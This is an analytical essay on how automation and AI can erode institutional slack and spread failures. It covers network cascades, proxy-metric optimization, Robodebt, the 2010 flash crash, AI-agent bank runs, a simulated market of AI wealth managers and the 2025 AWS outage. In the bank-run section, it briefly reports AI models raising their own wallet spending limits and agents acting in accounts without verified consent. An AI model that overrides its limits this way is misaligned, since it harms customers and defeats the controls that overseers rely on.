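If ten banks have $1 million each to spare, the threshold is $10 million. When one of them loses $8 million and all ten have lent to one another equally, the others can absorb the loss, and only the bank that suffered it fails. If the ten banks instead form two separate groups of five, the loss exceeds the $5 million available in its group, and all five fail. With a loss of $12 million, the divided network has fewer failures, five instead of ten, but more of the loss falls on depositors and the other creditors who are repaid first.

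Pooling slack works best when losses are small, and keeping banks separate works best when they are large. Having each bank borrow from only one other works poorly in both cases, because the whole loss passes to a single lender.

It is doubtful that these results carry over to data links. Gai and Kapadia keep each bank's total lending the same however many borrowers it has, so a new link makes the old ones less important. They note that if total lending grew more than in proportion to the number of links, extra links would only add risk. A hospital that adds an eleventh data feed doesn't automatically rely less on the other ten.

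### When the trouble is a wrong number

Nobody has yet located such a threshold in a real network of institutions that run on metrics. The physicist Jean-Philippe Bouchaud, who helped develop both the delay model and the supply model, reviews models of this type in *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026). He calls them plausible scenarios and says there is no "smoking gun" in the data. The models give good reason to expect thresholds in tightly coupled networks, but they don't show how close any hospital or insurer is to one. Applying them to proxy errors raises further problems, because a wrong number doesn't behave quite like a late train or an unpaid debt.

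A late input delays everything that waits for it, whereas random errors in bed counts partly cancel when a planner adds them up. They don't cancel when dispatch software sends an ambulance to the hospital with the highest count, because the software tends to choose a hospital that has overcounted. If ten hospitals have the same number of free beds and each count is typically wrong by two beds in either direction, the highest count is on average about three beds too high. This average error grows as the software compares more hospitals, so extra inputs do harm here, much as in the delay model.

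How institutions respond to shocks also matters. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and other economists showed in earlier work that when institutions respond in proportion to what they receive, good and bad shocks cancel to the same extent in sparse and dense networks. Debts are different because good news for one bank doesn't make up for another's default. A hospital that adjusts staffing in proportion to a forecast is closer to the proportional case, while one that closes its doors when a count reaches zero is closer to a default.

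A buffer also has to match the type of error. Spare minutes in a timetable absorb a delay whether or not anyone knows the cause, but they don't correct a wrong bed count.

Errors in metrics can also persist. The delay model has new disturbances and a fresh buffer at every step, but a stock or a cash reserve runs down, as Moran and colleagues point out for inventories. An insurer that overpays inflated claims by $1 million a month will use up a $12 million reserve in a year, however few links it has to other institutions. It needs to find the error, and a larger reserve only gives it more time to do so.

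Finally, institutions can enlarge the errors they receive. In the delay model, a node never passes on more delay than it received plus its own disturbance. In the bullwhip effect, however, each firm's orders vary more than the orders it receives. If each institution in a chain enlarges an incoming error by half and can then absorb two units of it, an error of 3 becomes 2.5 at the next institution, then 1.75, and soon disappears. An error of 5 becomes 5.5, then 6.25, and keeps growing. Raising every buffer from two units to three raises the threshold for growth from 4 to 6, but no fixed buffer size can stop every error.

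## Does optimization remove slack?

The pessimists expect competition to remove slack. But optimization could remove it even from an institution with no competitors, because the metrics being optimized usually don't measure slack.

### What the metric leaves out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about many attributes of the world but gives a machine a metric that counts only some of them. The attributes draw on a shared resource, so once it is fully used, raising one means lowering another. The metric rises with every attribute it counts, and the machine keeps raising the metric for as long as it can. If the machine settles in a final state, every attribute the metric omits will be at its lowest possible value.

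To prove this, suppose an attribute omitted from the metric were still above its minimum when the machine finished optimizing. The machine could lower that attribute slightly and use the freed resource to raise one the metric includes. That would raise the metric, so the machine could not have finished.

Suppose a hospital has 100 beds and can give each one to a planned patient or keep it free for emergencies. Its software maximizes the number of planned patients. The real value is the number of planned patients plus 8 × √(spare beds), so the first few spare beds add a lot of value and later ones add less.

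| Spare beds | Planned patients (the metric) | Real value |
|---|---|---|
| 36 | 64 | 112 |
| 16 | 84 | 116 |
| 4 | 96 | 112 |
| 0 | 100 | 100 |

At first, the software improves the hospital by filling spare beds. Once fewer than 16 spare beds remain, filling more makes the hospital worse, though the metric keeps rising. Filling the last four raises the metric by 4 and lowers the real value by 12. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find a similar rise and fall in real value in a model of a content recommendation system with four attributes, regardless of which two the metric counts.

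The theorem doesn't show that the final state is bad, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say it "may not even be suboptimal". According to Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization*, the final state is worse than the starting point if some omitted attribute is above its minimum today and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today. A hospital that starts with 36 spare beds meets this condition, because its value falls from 112 to 100. A hospital that starts with 81 spare beds has a value of only 91, so it gains from the software even if it ends up with no spare beds. The danger is greatest for institutions that already have a sensible amount of slack.

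Neth also points out that a floor can limit the damage. A hospital can't have fewer than zero spare beds, but it can put patients in corridors or leave them waiting in ambulances, so the real floor may be lower than it looks. The theorem covers only the end of the process, not its speed. A hospital that revises its plans once a year might stay near the best point for a long time, while software that adjusts bookings every hour could pass it in weeks.

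Real metrics can break the theorem's assumptions in ways that protect slack. If a target has a ceiling, such as treating 95 per cent of patients within four hours, exceeding it doesn't improve the score. And if a hospital without spare beds has to cancel planned operations when emergencies arrive, the cancellations lower its score, so the software will keep some beds free. Optimization therefore tends to preserve slack whose loss would soon hurt the institution's own score. It provides no incentive to keep beds that mainly prevent a neighboring hospital from overflowing, or that matter once in ten years.

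Adding slack to the metric, an obvious remedy, might not be enough. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) proves that a metric can take account of everything people value and still lead to disaster. In one of its examples, software controls two switches at a railway junction, which have four possible settings. The software's metric scores three of the settings correctly but gives the highest score to the one that causes a crash, so a powerful enough optimizer will choose it. With ten switches there are 1,024 settings, and one wrong score is still enough to cause a crash. These are worst cases, and the proof doesn't show how common such metrics are.

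The hospital has a more ordinary version of the problem. If its metric valued a spare bed at a tenth of a planned patient, the hospital would still score highest with no spare beds, but if a spare bed counted for more than a patient, it would score highest when empty.

People could also update the metric as conditions change. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this can work if the machine wastes nothing and doesn't change things faster than people can react. Neth objects that people would then have to measure the attributes they left out of the metric, often because those attributes were hard to measure.

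### Waiting times near full capacity

Managers may not notice the loss of slack in a queue, because they get much less warning than they would if each cut did a little more harm than the one before.

Imagine one hospital scanner, with patients who arrive at random and scans of varying length. (The formula below assumes that the lengths are exponentially distributed.) Let u be the share of the time that the scanner is busy, and W the average wait, measured in scan lengths. A new patient has to wait for everyone already there. Their average number is the arrival rate, u patients per scan length, times the average time each spends there, W + 1. Each of them takes up one scan length on average, including the patient in the scanner, because under this assumption a scan in progress has on average a full scan length still to run. So

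W = u(W + 1), which gives W = u/(1 − u).

The wait is 4 scan lengths at 80 per cent utilization, 9 at 90 per cent and 19 at 95 per cent. If a scan takes 20 minutes, patients wait 80 minutes, three hours and more than six hours respectively. Going from 80 to 90 per cent lets the hospital scan 12.5 per cent more patients, but going from 90 to 95 adds only 5.6 per cent and more than doubles the wait. A manager who has just raised utilization from 50 to 60 per cent has seen the wait grow by only ten minutes, and could easily conclude that spare capacity was mostly waste.

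The queue also takes time to grow. In this model, the wait takes roughly 1/(1 − √u)² scan lengths to approach its new average. At 80 per cent utilization that is about 90 scans, or 30 hours of continuous operation. At 95 per cent it is about 1,560 scans, or three weeks, so a one-week trial of the busier schedule would understate the eventual wait.

These figures don't apply directly to hospital wards, where many beds serve one stream of patients. A large pool of beds can be fuller before waits grow, but waits then grow more abruptly. English hospitals fill 92 per cent of their general beds, which could be above or below the level at which this happens.

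Better scheduling shortens queues by making arrivals more even. By a standard approximation, the wait is proportional to u/(1 − u), where u is the scanner's utilization, times a measure of how irregular arrivals and scan times are. If software halves that measure, the wait at 90 per cent utilization falls from 9 scan lengths to 4.5. But if the hospital then books enough patients to reach 95 per cent, the wait rises to 9.5. The hospital does more scans for about the same wait, but the scanner has half as much idle time to catch up after a breakdown.

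### Calm periods and the edge of a cliff

The economist Hyman Minsky described a cycle of this kind in finance. After a crash, governments limit the risks banks may take. The limits work, so people come to think finance is safer than it is. As memories of the crash fade, the limits look like a needless expense and governments gradually remove them, which sets up the next crash.

Moran, Pijpers and colleagues (2023), in *Critical fragility in socio-technical systems*, extend this argument to railways, supply chains and other systems that run to a schedule. Many trains can't leave until the crew of another train arrives, so railways keep reserve crews. An operator whose trains have run well for a long time may decide that it is paying these crews to do nothing. Manufacturers likewise reduce their stocks, or sign an exclusive contract with a supplier for better terms. Each saving is reasonable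 for the firm that makes it, and competition pushes other firms to do the same. Moran and colleagues argue that these savings together bring the system to "the edge of a cliff", the critical buffer below which delays pile up.

This account of competition is plausible but still an assumption. Martin and colleagues make the same argument for supply networks, but they state that they don't model the cost of holding stock, so firms in their model never choose to hold less.

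The supporting data are also ambiguous. Dutch imports grew by an average of 7.5 per cent a year between 1950 and 2022, with typical deviations from that average of about the same size. Moran and colleagues find this much variation remarkable for a total of so many separate flows, and suggest that closeness to instability partly explains it. But a few very large firms, or shocks that hit every firm at once, could produce similar swings.

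It also matters whether operators stop at the edge or go over it. Bouchaud compares an epidemic with a growing sandpile. In an epidemic, people take precautions as infections rise and drop them as infections fall, which can hold R, the number of new cases that each case causes, close to 1. A railway that brings back reserve crews after a few bad weeks would behave the same way. A growing sandpile has no such correction, so its slope gets steeper until a landslide brings it down, and by then R may be well above 1.

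In Bouchaud's sandpile equation, R rises at a steady rate μ, and falling grains disturb the slope at a rate γ. On average, R overshoots 1 by an amount proportional to √(μ/γ) before the landslide. If AI let managers cut slack twice as fast and also halved the rate of small disturbances, μ/γ would quadruple and the overshoot would double. With fewer disturbances, managers would have fewer chances to discover that the buffers were too thin. The larger overshoot matters only if managers ignore milder warnings, such as longer delays, as R approaches 1.

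### French stocks in the COVID-19 shock

China locked down several weeks before Europe in early 2020, which let economists separate the effect of a shortage of Chinese supplies from the general slump that followed. Lafrogne-Joussier, Martin and Mejean (2023), in *Supply shocks in supply chains*, compared French firms that bought inputs from China just before the lockdown with similar firms that did not. Between February and June, the exposed firms' domestic sales fell 5.5 per cent and their exports 5 per cent relative to the other firms.

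Firms with large inventories, defined as the top fifth of their industry by the ratio of inventory to sales in 2018, absorbed the shock better. Exports by exposed firms in this group did not differ significantly from those of unexposed firms, while exposed firms with smaller inventories exported less. The accounts don't separate supplies from finished goods, and firms with large inventories may have been better prepared in other ways. The shock was also brief, so the result may not hold for a shortage that lasts a year.

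Martin and colleagues cite this research to support keeping alternative suppliers as well as stocks, but Lafrogne-Joussier and colleagues found no benefit from buying the same inputs from several countries before the shock. Some firms that had relied on China alone found new suppliers afterward, which fits Perrow's picture of a web.

The study shows that stock is useful in a crisis. It doesn't show that firms had been running it down, but it helps explain why they might. A 5 per cent fall in sales over five months is about 2 per cent of a year's sales. At a profit margin of 20 per cent, the firm loses profit worth 0.4 per cent of annual sales. If another 30 days of stock would have prevented this loss, and holding stock costs 10 per cent of its value a year, the extra stock would cost about 0.8 per cent of annual sales. It would pay for itself only if there were two such shocks every year.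 The margin and the holding cost are assumptions, but a firm could have good financial reasons to do without the stock. The calculation leaves out its customers' losses from late deliveries.

### Robodebt and the loss of human checks

Australia's Robodebt scheme cut a different kind of slack, the time that officials spent checking. The government's welfare agency had long compared what people on benefits said they earned with what employers reported to the tax office. When the mismatch was large, an official examined the file. Officials did about 20,000 of these reviews a year, concentrated on the cases most likely to involve an overpayment, according to the law blog Barnold Law (2023). By late 2016 the automated scheme was sending out more than 20,000 debt notifications a week, according to the legal magazine LSJ. A year at that rate would have produced about 50 notifications for every file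 that officials used to review, though the figures are only roughly comparable because a notification is not the same as a completed review.

The Robodebt scheme relied on a poor proxy metric. It often spread a person's annual income evenly across the year, although benefits depend on what people earn each fortnight. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and then lost their job would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the months on benefits. The *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* found that averaging, as the government used it, was inaccurate and unlawful.

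Officials might have caught many of these errors by looking at the files. According to a passage of the commission's report quoted by Self-Employed Australia, officials had probably already found most of the overpayments for those years in the files they had reviewed. The remaining mismatches were more likely to have an innocent explanation, so human review would have been especially useful for them.

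Much of the checking passed to the people who received the letters. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* describes how they had to check the tax office's figures and submit payslips and bank statements online. For some periods the letters gave no telephone number. The agency then had to hire short-term staff, who lacked the expertise, to answer enquiries.

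According to *Accountability and justice*, the report of a Senate inquiry, the scheme raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in illegitimate debts against about 433,000 people. The false debts also spread beyond the agency, which passed some of them to private debt collectors, and people who owed money could lose their tax refunds. This was a cascading metric failure because other organizations acted on the wrong figure. The scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts on averaged income alone until November 2019.

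Robodebt shows that automation can remove human checks on a large scale, and that restoring them can take years even when the errors are publicly known. It doesn't show that AI usually has this effect, because the calculation was simple arithmetic and the government adopted it to save money, without any pressure from competitors.

### When slack returns, or was never needed

Institutions also rebuild slack after things go wrong. Bank capital rose after the 2008 crisis, and some manufacturers added stock after the shortages that began in 2020. Moran and colleagues acknowledge that the pandemic and the war in Ukraine led firms to find suppliers closer to home and to use more of them. In Australia, InDaily Queensland's *Government follows robodebt report in full, meaning more humans at Centrelink* (2023) quotes the minister responsible for government services as saying that the government had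 created thousands of permanent public service jobs since Robodebt. This is a politician's account of the government's own record, and it doesn't include how many of the new staff check decisions.

These cases count against the idea that slack only shrinks. They are consistent with the view of Minsky, who expected people to build safeguards after a crisis and dismantle them later. A better test would be whether the new buffers survive ten or fifteen years without a crisis.

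A stronger objection is that institutions may need less slack if they can predict better. Suppose a hospital's forecasts of tomorrow's demand are typically wrong by 10 beds, and the errors follow a bell curve. To run out on only one day in a hundred, it needs 2.33 × 10, or about 23, spare beds. If new software halves the typical error to 5 beds, 12 spare beds give the same protection. The hospital needed the other 11 only because its old forecasts were less accurate, so it can now use them for patients.

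That is true only while the forecasts stay accurate. If an epidemic made the software no better than the old method, a hospital with 12 spare beds would run out on about one day in nine. Whether better forecasts justify smaller buffers therefore depends on how accurate the forecasts are on bad days, which are rare in the data developers use to train and test the software.

### What data would settle the matter

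The French stock figures date from 2018 and Robodebt did not use machine learning, so neither measures the effect of AI on slack. The beer game comes a little closer to measuring it, because its players pay for unsold beer as well as for unfilled orders. The better AI agents had lower total costs than the students, but those totals don't show whether the agents held less stock or ran out less often.

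Hospitals and firms adopt forecasting software at different times, so researchers could compare early adopters with similar institutions that still use older methods. They would need to know, before and after the change, how many days of stock each firm holds, how many staffed beds each hospital keeps free and how many minutes an official spends on each decision. They would also need the forecast errors, because a smaller buffer may reflect a better forecast. The most useful measure would be the buffer divided by the typical forecast error, calculated separately for ordinary weeks and the worst ones. If this ratio held steady in the worst weeks, the optimists would be right that better information had replaced the slack, but if it fell, institutions would be running greater risks than before.

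The same data could test the role of competition. If competition is the main cause, slack should shrink faster among firms with many competitors than in public agencies that adopt similar software. If it shrinks at the same rate in both, budgets and incomplete metrics are more likely explanations.

Researchers could see whether a system was getting closer to collapse while it was still working. In the simplest model in Bouchaud's 2026 review, a disturbed system returns to normal at a rate κ. Its typical recovery time is 1/κ, and the variance of its fluctuations is proportional to 1/κ, so halving κ doubles both. A hospital could track how long its wards take to return to their usual occupancy after an ordinary busy day. Recovery time is the clearer warning because, unlike the variance, it doesn't depend on the size of the shocks in this model.

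## Does automation leave too little time to intervene?

A warning such as slower recovery is useful only if somebody can act on it before the errors spread. So whether a link is tightly coupled depends partly on how fast people can respond. Ten minutes is long enough for a nurse to redirect an ambulance by radio, but not for an insurer to change its prices.

A speed ratio makes the comparison explicit:

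speed ratio = time needed to notice, decide and act ÷ time an error takes to cross one link.

Suppose a hospital's bed count is wrong, and staff need 20 minutes to notice, 5 to find a manager and 5 to contact an ambulance already on its way. If the ambulance arrives in 15 minutes, the ratio of correction time to available time is 30 ÷ 15 = 2, and the correction comes too late. Software that spots the mistake within seconds lowers the ratio to about 0.7, and the ambulance turns round in time.

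The damage also depends on R, the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes. If R is 1.5 and people stop a cascade after three steps, the last step contains about three new failures (1.5³). If automation then makes errors spread ten times as fast but only halves the response time, the cascade runs for 15 steps, and the last one contains about 440 new failures. If the response had also become ten times as fast, the cascade would have been no larger than before. When R is below 1, a cascade dies out by itself and speed matters much less. The pessimists are therefore right only if automation speeds up errors more than corrections and R is above 1.

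### The flash crash of 2010

Finance has the best records of these times because exchanges log trades to a fraction of a second. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down more than 4 per cent fell another 5 to 6 per cent within minutes, then rebounded almost as quickly. Two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), reconstructed the events in their *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*.

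The investment company Waddell & Reed wanted to protect itself against falling share prices by selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures on the S&P 500 share index. It used a program instead of asking a broker to manage the sale or handling it itself. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program sold at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time. The program used volume as a proxy metric for liquidity, the amount a market can absorb without a large change in price. This usually works, because a busy market tends to have more buyers.

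That afternoon many of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose software holds contracts only briefly. They soon sold the contracts, largely to one another. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes the regulators' finding that in 14 seconds these firms traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49 per cent of the total, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Total volume was therefore about 55,000 contracts, so the 9 per cent rule allowed the program to sell nearly 5,000 more, although the high-frequency traders had taken on only about 200.

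A simple model shows how such a rule can feed itself. If other traders pass each contract on m times after the program sells it, then

next minute's sales = 0.09 × [unrelated volume + (1 + m) × this minute's sales].

Each contract sold now leads to 0.09 × (1 + m) further sales a minute later. That is only 0.09 when m = 0, but it reaches 1 when m is about 10, and the selling can then sustain itself without any unrelated volume. We can't infer the true value of m from the 27,000 trades, because many of those contracts had not come from the program.

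The program sold its 75,000 contracts in about 20 minutes. The regulators found that the same company had made a similar sale within the previous year, partly by hand and partly with programs that also took price and time into account. In that earlier sale, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

By 2:45 p.m. prices were falling too fast for people to intervene. Duffy (2010), the head of the exchange company CME Group, told the US Senate that prices fell 12.75 points, more than 1 per cent, in about half a second, which is barely long enough for a person to see a price and press a key. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. According to IFM (2011), traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause but not trade, and the pause began just as the contract hit its low for the day. Prices steadied when trading resumed and then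 rose.

The selling program kept running until about 2:51, and the market absorbed its sales while prices were rising. This suggests that the problem was how fast it sold relative to how fast buyers arrived, rather than how much it had to sell. But one episode can't rule out that bargain hunters would have arrived at that price without a pause. CME Group (2010) was also defending its own system when it urged regulators to require similar pauses in other markets.

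Waddell & Reed denied that its sale was disruptive. In FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe*, the company points out that it accounted for only about 1 per cent of the day's trading, and that markets normally absorb trades of that size easily. Both statements can be true even if the sale was disruptive, because a day's volume is a poor guide to how many buyers there are in a particular minute. *The Flash Crash*, an analysis of the exchange's records, found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and traded in the same way as on the three previous days. That fits Perrow's idea of a system accident, in which the ordinary behavior of several parts combines to cause a failure.

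The pause did not protect every market. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) notes that the regulators identified two liquidity crises, one in the futures and one in individual shares. Over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices far from those of moments earlier. Some traders were also working from old information. According to ForexLive (2010), New York Stock Exchange quotes for 1,665 securities were delayed by 5 to 20 seconds or more for over five minutes, so some delays were longer than the whole pause. The exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades later, but institutions cannot reverse the effects of a postponed operation or a missed emergency call in the same way.

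### From Washington Mutual to Silicon Valley Bank

A bank run leaves people more time to intervene than a flash crash does, but that time has been shrinking. In September 2008, before mobile banking was common, customers of the savings bank Washington Mutual withdrew $16.7 billion, roughly 9 per cent of its deposits, in about ten days. On 9 March 2023 customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion, nearly a quarter of its deposits, in a single day. The bank expected them to withdraw another $100 billion the next day.

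A bank with enough cash to cover 15 per cent of its deposits would run out in about 17 days at Washington Mutual's average rate of withdrawals, and in about 15 hours at Silicon Valley Bank's. US regulators usually close a failing bank on a Friday evening so that they have the weekend to find a buyer, but they closed Silicon Valley Bank on a Friday morning.

Phones and websites explain only part of the difference. Most of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were above the government insurance limit, and many belonged to technology companies with the same investors, who told them to withdraw their money. Washington Mutual had far more ordinary savers with insured accounts. A review by the US Federal Reserve also found that Silicon Valley Bank could not quickly move the assets it needed to pledge for an emergency loan. The bank's managers knew about the run, but they could not use their remaining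 slack in time.

AI agents could shorten the time further. Michael Barr, a Federal Reserve governor, discussed the possibility on 16 November 2026 in a speech on *some potential financial stability implications of artificial intelligence* (quoted in Charles, 2026, *Fed Governor Warns That AI Can Access Your Bank Account Without Permission*). Customers once had to make transfers themselves, but an agent could move their money as soon as it noticed that another bank paid more interest or that their own bank looked unstable. Barr thinks this could accelerate runs "that unfold in minutes", too fast for banks to raise cash or for regulators to step in.

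Such a run could happen even if only some customers had agents. If agents controlled slightly more than 15 per cent of deposits at the bank with 15 per cent in cash, and all withdrew them in response to the same signal, the bank would run out of cash before most customers had heard of a problem. The signal could even be a proxy error, such as a false report about the bank's losses, because the withdrawals would cause the trouble that the agents were trying to avoid.

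Some evidence suggests that agents are reaching bank accounts. Barr said that major banks had found agents attempting to act in customers' accounts when the bank could not verify that the customer had agreed. Charles also reports that bots have made more than 138 million transactions through a payment system from the cryptocurrency company Coinbase, and that nine out of ten AI models raised their own spending limits on wallets from another company, Circle. Neither figure measures how much money agents could withdraw from banks, but the second shows that a spending limit can't be relied on to restrain an agent that can change it.

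Representative Bill Foster told regulators in June 2026 that with AI agents, Silicon Valley Bank could have failed in seconds instead of hours, according to Banking Dive. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, reports that technical hurdles and depositors' inertia make such a run unlikely in the near future. An agent with standing permission to move money would remove the inertia, but not the technical hurdles. Many ordinary transfers between US banks still take a business day or more, though instant payments are spreading.

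Barr's proposed guardrails include strict authentication, limits on what agents can do and proof that the customer has agreed to the specific action. Requiring that proof would restore some human delay, because the customer would have to approve each withdrawal, but frightened customers could still all approve within the same hour.

Supervisors also need to notice the run. Barr, while in an earlier post at the Federal Reserve, said that supervisors lack information when deposits move quickly and need real-time data (American Banker, *Fed's Barr says supervisors need more data on deposit flows*). They would also need past figures, because a large withdrawal may be normal for a particular bank on payday.

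### A simulation of AI wealth managers

Barr also warned that trading models might react alike, but said generative AI was not yet widely used for autonomous trading, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) simulates a share market in which AI agents manage part of the money. Its results come entirely from the simulation because data on real agents' trades do not yet exist at scale.

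The simulated market has 20 stocks. Their underlying returns are drawn from the prices of 20 large US companies between 1990 and 2022, in blocks of about 20 days so that calm and turbulent periods stay together. Each client has an agent that runs on one of several AI models. The agent forms a view of each stock, chooses a portfolio, checks its risk every day and trades. Kohli based the models' market shares on chatbot use in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5 per cent, and took the overlap between the models' views from research on real models. A trade's effect on prices grows with the square root of its size, so selling four times as much lowers prices only twice as far.

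Half of the agents use a rule that cuts risk when markets become turbulent:

share of money in equities = normal share × (target volatility ÷ estimated volatility), up to the normal share.

For a client who normally has 60 per cent in equities, the target is 12 per cent a year. If the estimate rises to 16 per cent, the agent cuts equities to 60 × 12/16 = 45 per cent. Like banks' value-at-risk limits, this rule makes many investors sell at the same time. Thirty per cent of agents follow a second rule and halve a client's equities after a loss of more than 15 per cent. Clients also consult their agents more often after large market moves, which adds to trading at those times.

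For comparison, Kohli simulated traditional automated advisers with the same views. These advisers review each client every 21 trading days, with different clients on different days, and ignore small departures from the intended portfolio.

Kohli's main measure is the tail loss, meaning the five-day market fall from the agents' own trades that is exceeded only 1 per cent of the time. The tail loss is about 1.4 per cent when agents manage 5 per cent of the market and 2.2 per cent when they manage 15 per cent. This is 1.47 to 1.90 times as large as with the traditional advisers, depending on how much money the agents manage. At 5 per cent of the market the ratio is 1.82, with a margin of error of 0.79 either way, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

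The comparison also changes more than speed. The traditional advisers act on different days and trade less readily, and either difference could reduce their tail loss. Because the simulation moves in one-day steps, it can't show what happens when agents react within seconds. It is better evidence that frequent, simultaneous automated selling is dangerous than that reacting within seconds is.

Greater reliance on a few AI models did not increase the tail loss, although at current market shares the agents' views are about as varied as those of two independent investors, however many clients there are. An agent that likes one share usually sells another to buy it, so shared opinions mostly move money between companies. The whole market falls when the risk rules make agents sell everything at once. Concentration did matter when Kohli gave one provider's agents false bad news. The market fell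 by about 1.05 per cent if that provider had 80 per cent of clients and 0.19 per cent if it had 10 per cent.

The remedies had correspondingly different effects.

| Change to the agents, at 5 per cent of the market | Change in tail loss |
|---|---|
| Spread each trade over five days | −24% |
| Vary the settings of the risk rules between clients | −52% |
| Cap agents' trading when their total trades are unusually large | −35% |
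| All three together | −63% |
| Ten AI providers of equal size | About 0% |
| Large random changes to agents' views | +12% |

Together, the first three measures cut the tail loss by 63 per cent. They would cut it by about 76 per cent (1 − 0.76 × 0.48 × 0.65) if they worked independently, but they partly prevent the same selling. Across 14 alternative versions of the model, the cut ranged from 59 to 70 per cent, with no measurable cost to clients. With all three measures in place, the cap applied on 0.7 per cent of days, compared with 14.6 per cent when Kohli used it alone.

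Whether slower trading is the better remedy depends on the rule the agents follow. When every agent followed the volatility rule, varying the settings cut the tail loss by 65 per cent, while slower trading cut it by 19 per cent. All the agents were responding to the same market turbulence, which slower trading did not remove. When every agent instead sold after a 15 per cent loss, slower trading cut the tail loss by 34 per cent, and varying the settings had no clear effect.

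Kohli also replayed real crises with agents managing 10 per cent of the market. The agents deepened the 2020 crash by about 8.6 percentage points, or by 2.5 points with the three measures in place. In the slower declines of 2008 and 2022, they did not make the lowest point lower, because they sold early and had started buying again before prices reached it. Automated selling therefore did the most harm when the original shock was also fast.

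Someone watching annual volatility would barely notice the agents, because it was 19.5 per cent without them and 19.7 per cent when they managed 15 per cent of the market. An index based on the agents' total trades was a much better guide to later tail losses than volatility, so supervisors would have more time to intervene if firms reported those totals. The model leaves out traders who might anticipate the agents' sales. These traders could steady the market by buying the cheap shares, or make the fall worse by selling first.

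### Delays outside finance

Other institutions can seldom act on one another in seconds. An ambulance has to drive to the hospital, and a factory has to wait for parts. Law also adds delays. European Union rules generally make a public buyer wait at least ten days between announcing the winner of a large contract and signing it, so that losing bidders have time to challenge the result, for example if software scored the bids wrongly.

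Some of these delays are getting shorter for good reasons. Since January 2026, a US federal rule has required private Medicare plans, among others, to answer ordinary requests for prior authorization within seven days and urgent ones within 72 hours. Faster answers help patients waiting for treatment but leave reviewers less time to find mistakes.

A delay helps only if it comes before the harm. The ten days before a contract are useful because nobody has yet acted on the decision. The weeks between an order and its delivery can instead cause harm, as in the bullwhip effect.

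Errors that spread slowly can also do harm if correction is slow enough. Australia's Robodebt scheme kept raising false debts for about three years after public criticism began, because the people who noticed the error lacked the authority to stop the scheme.

The number of human reviewers can also be misleading. If software decides 10,000 benefit claims a day and ten officials must approve them all, each official has about 29 seconds per claim in an eight-hour day. The agency can truthfully say that a person approves every claim, although nobody has time to read the file properly. Judging how much human delay remains in automated credit, benefits or insurance requires knowing how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they overrule the software, but institutions rarely publish either figure.

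The same officials could check a random sample of 960 claims, spending five minutes on each. If 1 per cent of all decisions were wrong, a sample of 300 would have a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one error. Sampling could therefore let the officials stop a common fault on its first day, provided they recognize the error and can suspend the software. It would not protect every claimant, and a rare error could go unnoticed for much longer.

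### Automatic correction

The five-second pause in 2010 is also good evidence for the optimists, because software started it and no person could have reacted as quickly. Other automatic checks act before any harm occurs. According to a CFTC statement, the exchanges CME and ICE automatically reject orders at unreasonable prices or above a maximum size. Such checks lower the speed ratio almost to zero for the errors they cover.

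Automated checks cover only errors that someone has described in advance. Each of Waddell & Reed's orders could have an ordinary size and price even though the rate of selling was dangerous. Prices triggered the trading pause, while the selling program responded only to volume. If both had used volume, the pause mechanism could have misclassified the crash as a healthy market.

More frequent checks also need to be more accurate. If a check raises a false alarm once in a thousand runs, a hospital that runs it hourly has a false alarm about every six weeks. If the hospital runs it every minute, it has one or two a day, and staff may start to ignore the alarms. Requiring two alarms in a row would reduce the number of false alarms but add a minute's delay.

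An exchange can also stop trading for five seconds with little harm, but an emergency department can't stop treating patients while someone checks the bed count, so its software needs a safe fallback. In the ambulance example, that could be the last count a nurse confirmed and a rule that dispatchers phone the ward before sending more patients.

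## Do shared models and automated links create failures no one foresaw?

Automatic checks may miss a failure that nobody imagined, and automation could produce such failures in two ways. Programs that each work as designed can interact in an unplanned way. Many institutions can also depend on the same program and all fail when it does, which is called a common-mode failure. A hospital and an insurer can stop working on the same morning this way, even if they have no link and have never exchanged data.

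The two problems need different remedies, because cutting the links between institutions limits unplanned interactions but doesn't remove a shared fault. Two recent computer outages, neither of which began with an AI model, are nearly pure cases, and the companies responsible published detailed accounts of both.

### The Amazon outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other companies. On the night of 19 October 2025, customers and many of AWS's own services lost contact with the DynamoDB database in its northern Virginia data centers. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the fault to software that maintains DynamoDB's entries in the domain name system, the internet's address book.

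One program, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan that lists the addresses to use. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. The copies run independently in separate locations, so the work can continue if one fails. That night one Enactor was unusually slow. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but by the time it reached DynamoDB's main address, a second Enactor had installed a much newer plan there. The slow Enactor replaced the new plan with its old one. The second Enactor then deleted outdated plans as usual, including the one the slow Enactor had just installed. This left DynamoDB's main address with an empty entry and the records too inconsistent for any Enactor to repair, so engineers had to intervene manually.

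This closely fits Perrow's definition of a system accident. Checking a plan before using it, retrying after a delay and deleting old plans are all sensible steps, and they did harm only because they happened in a particular order. The parts that interacted were the copies AWS had added for safety, as Sagan's argument about backups would lead us to expect.

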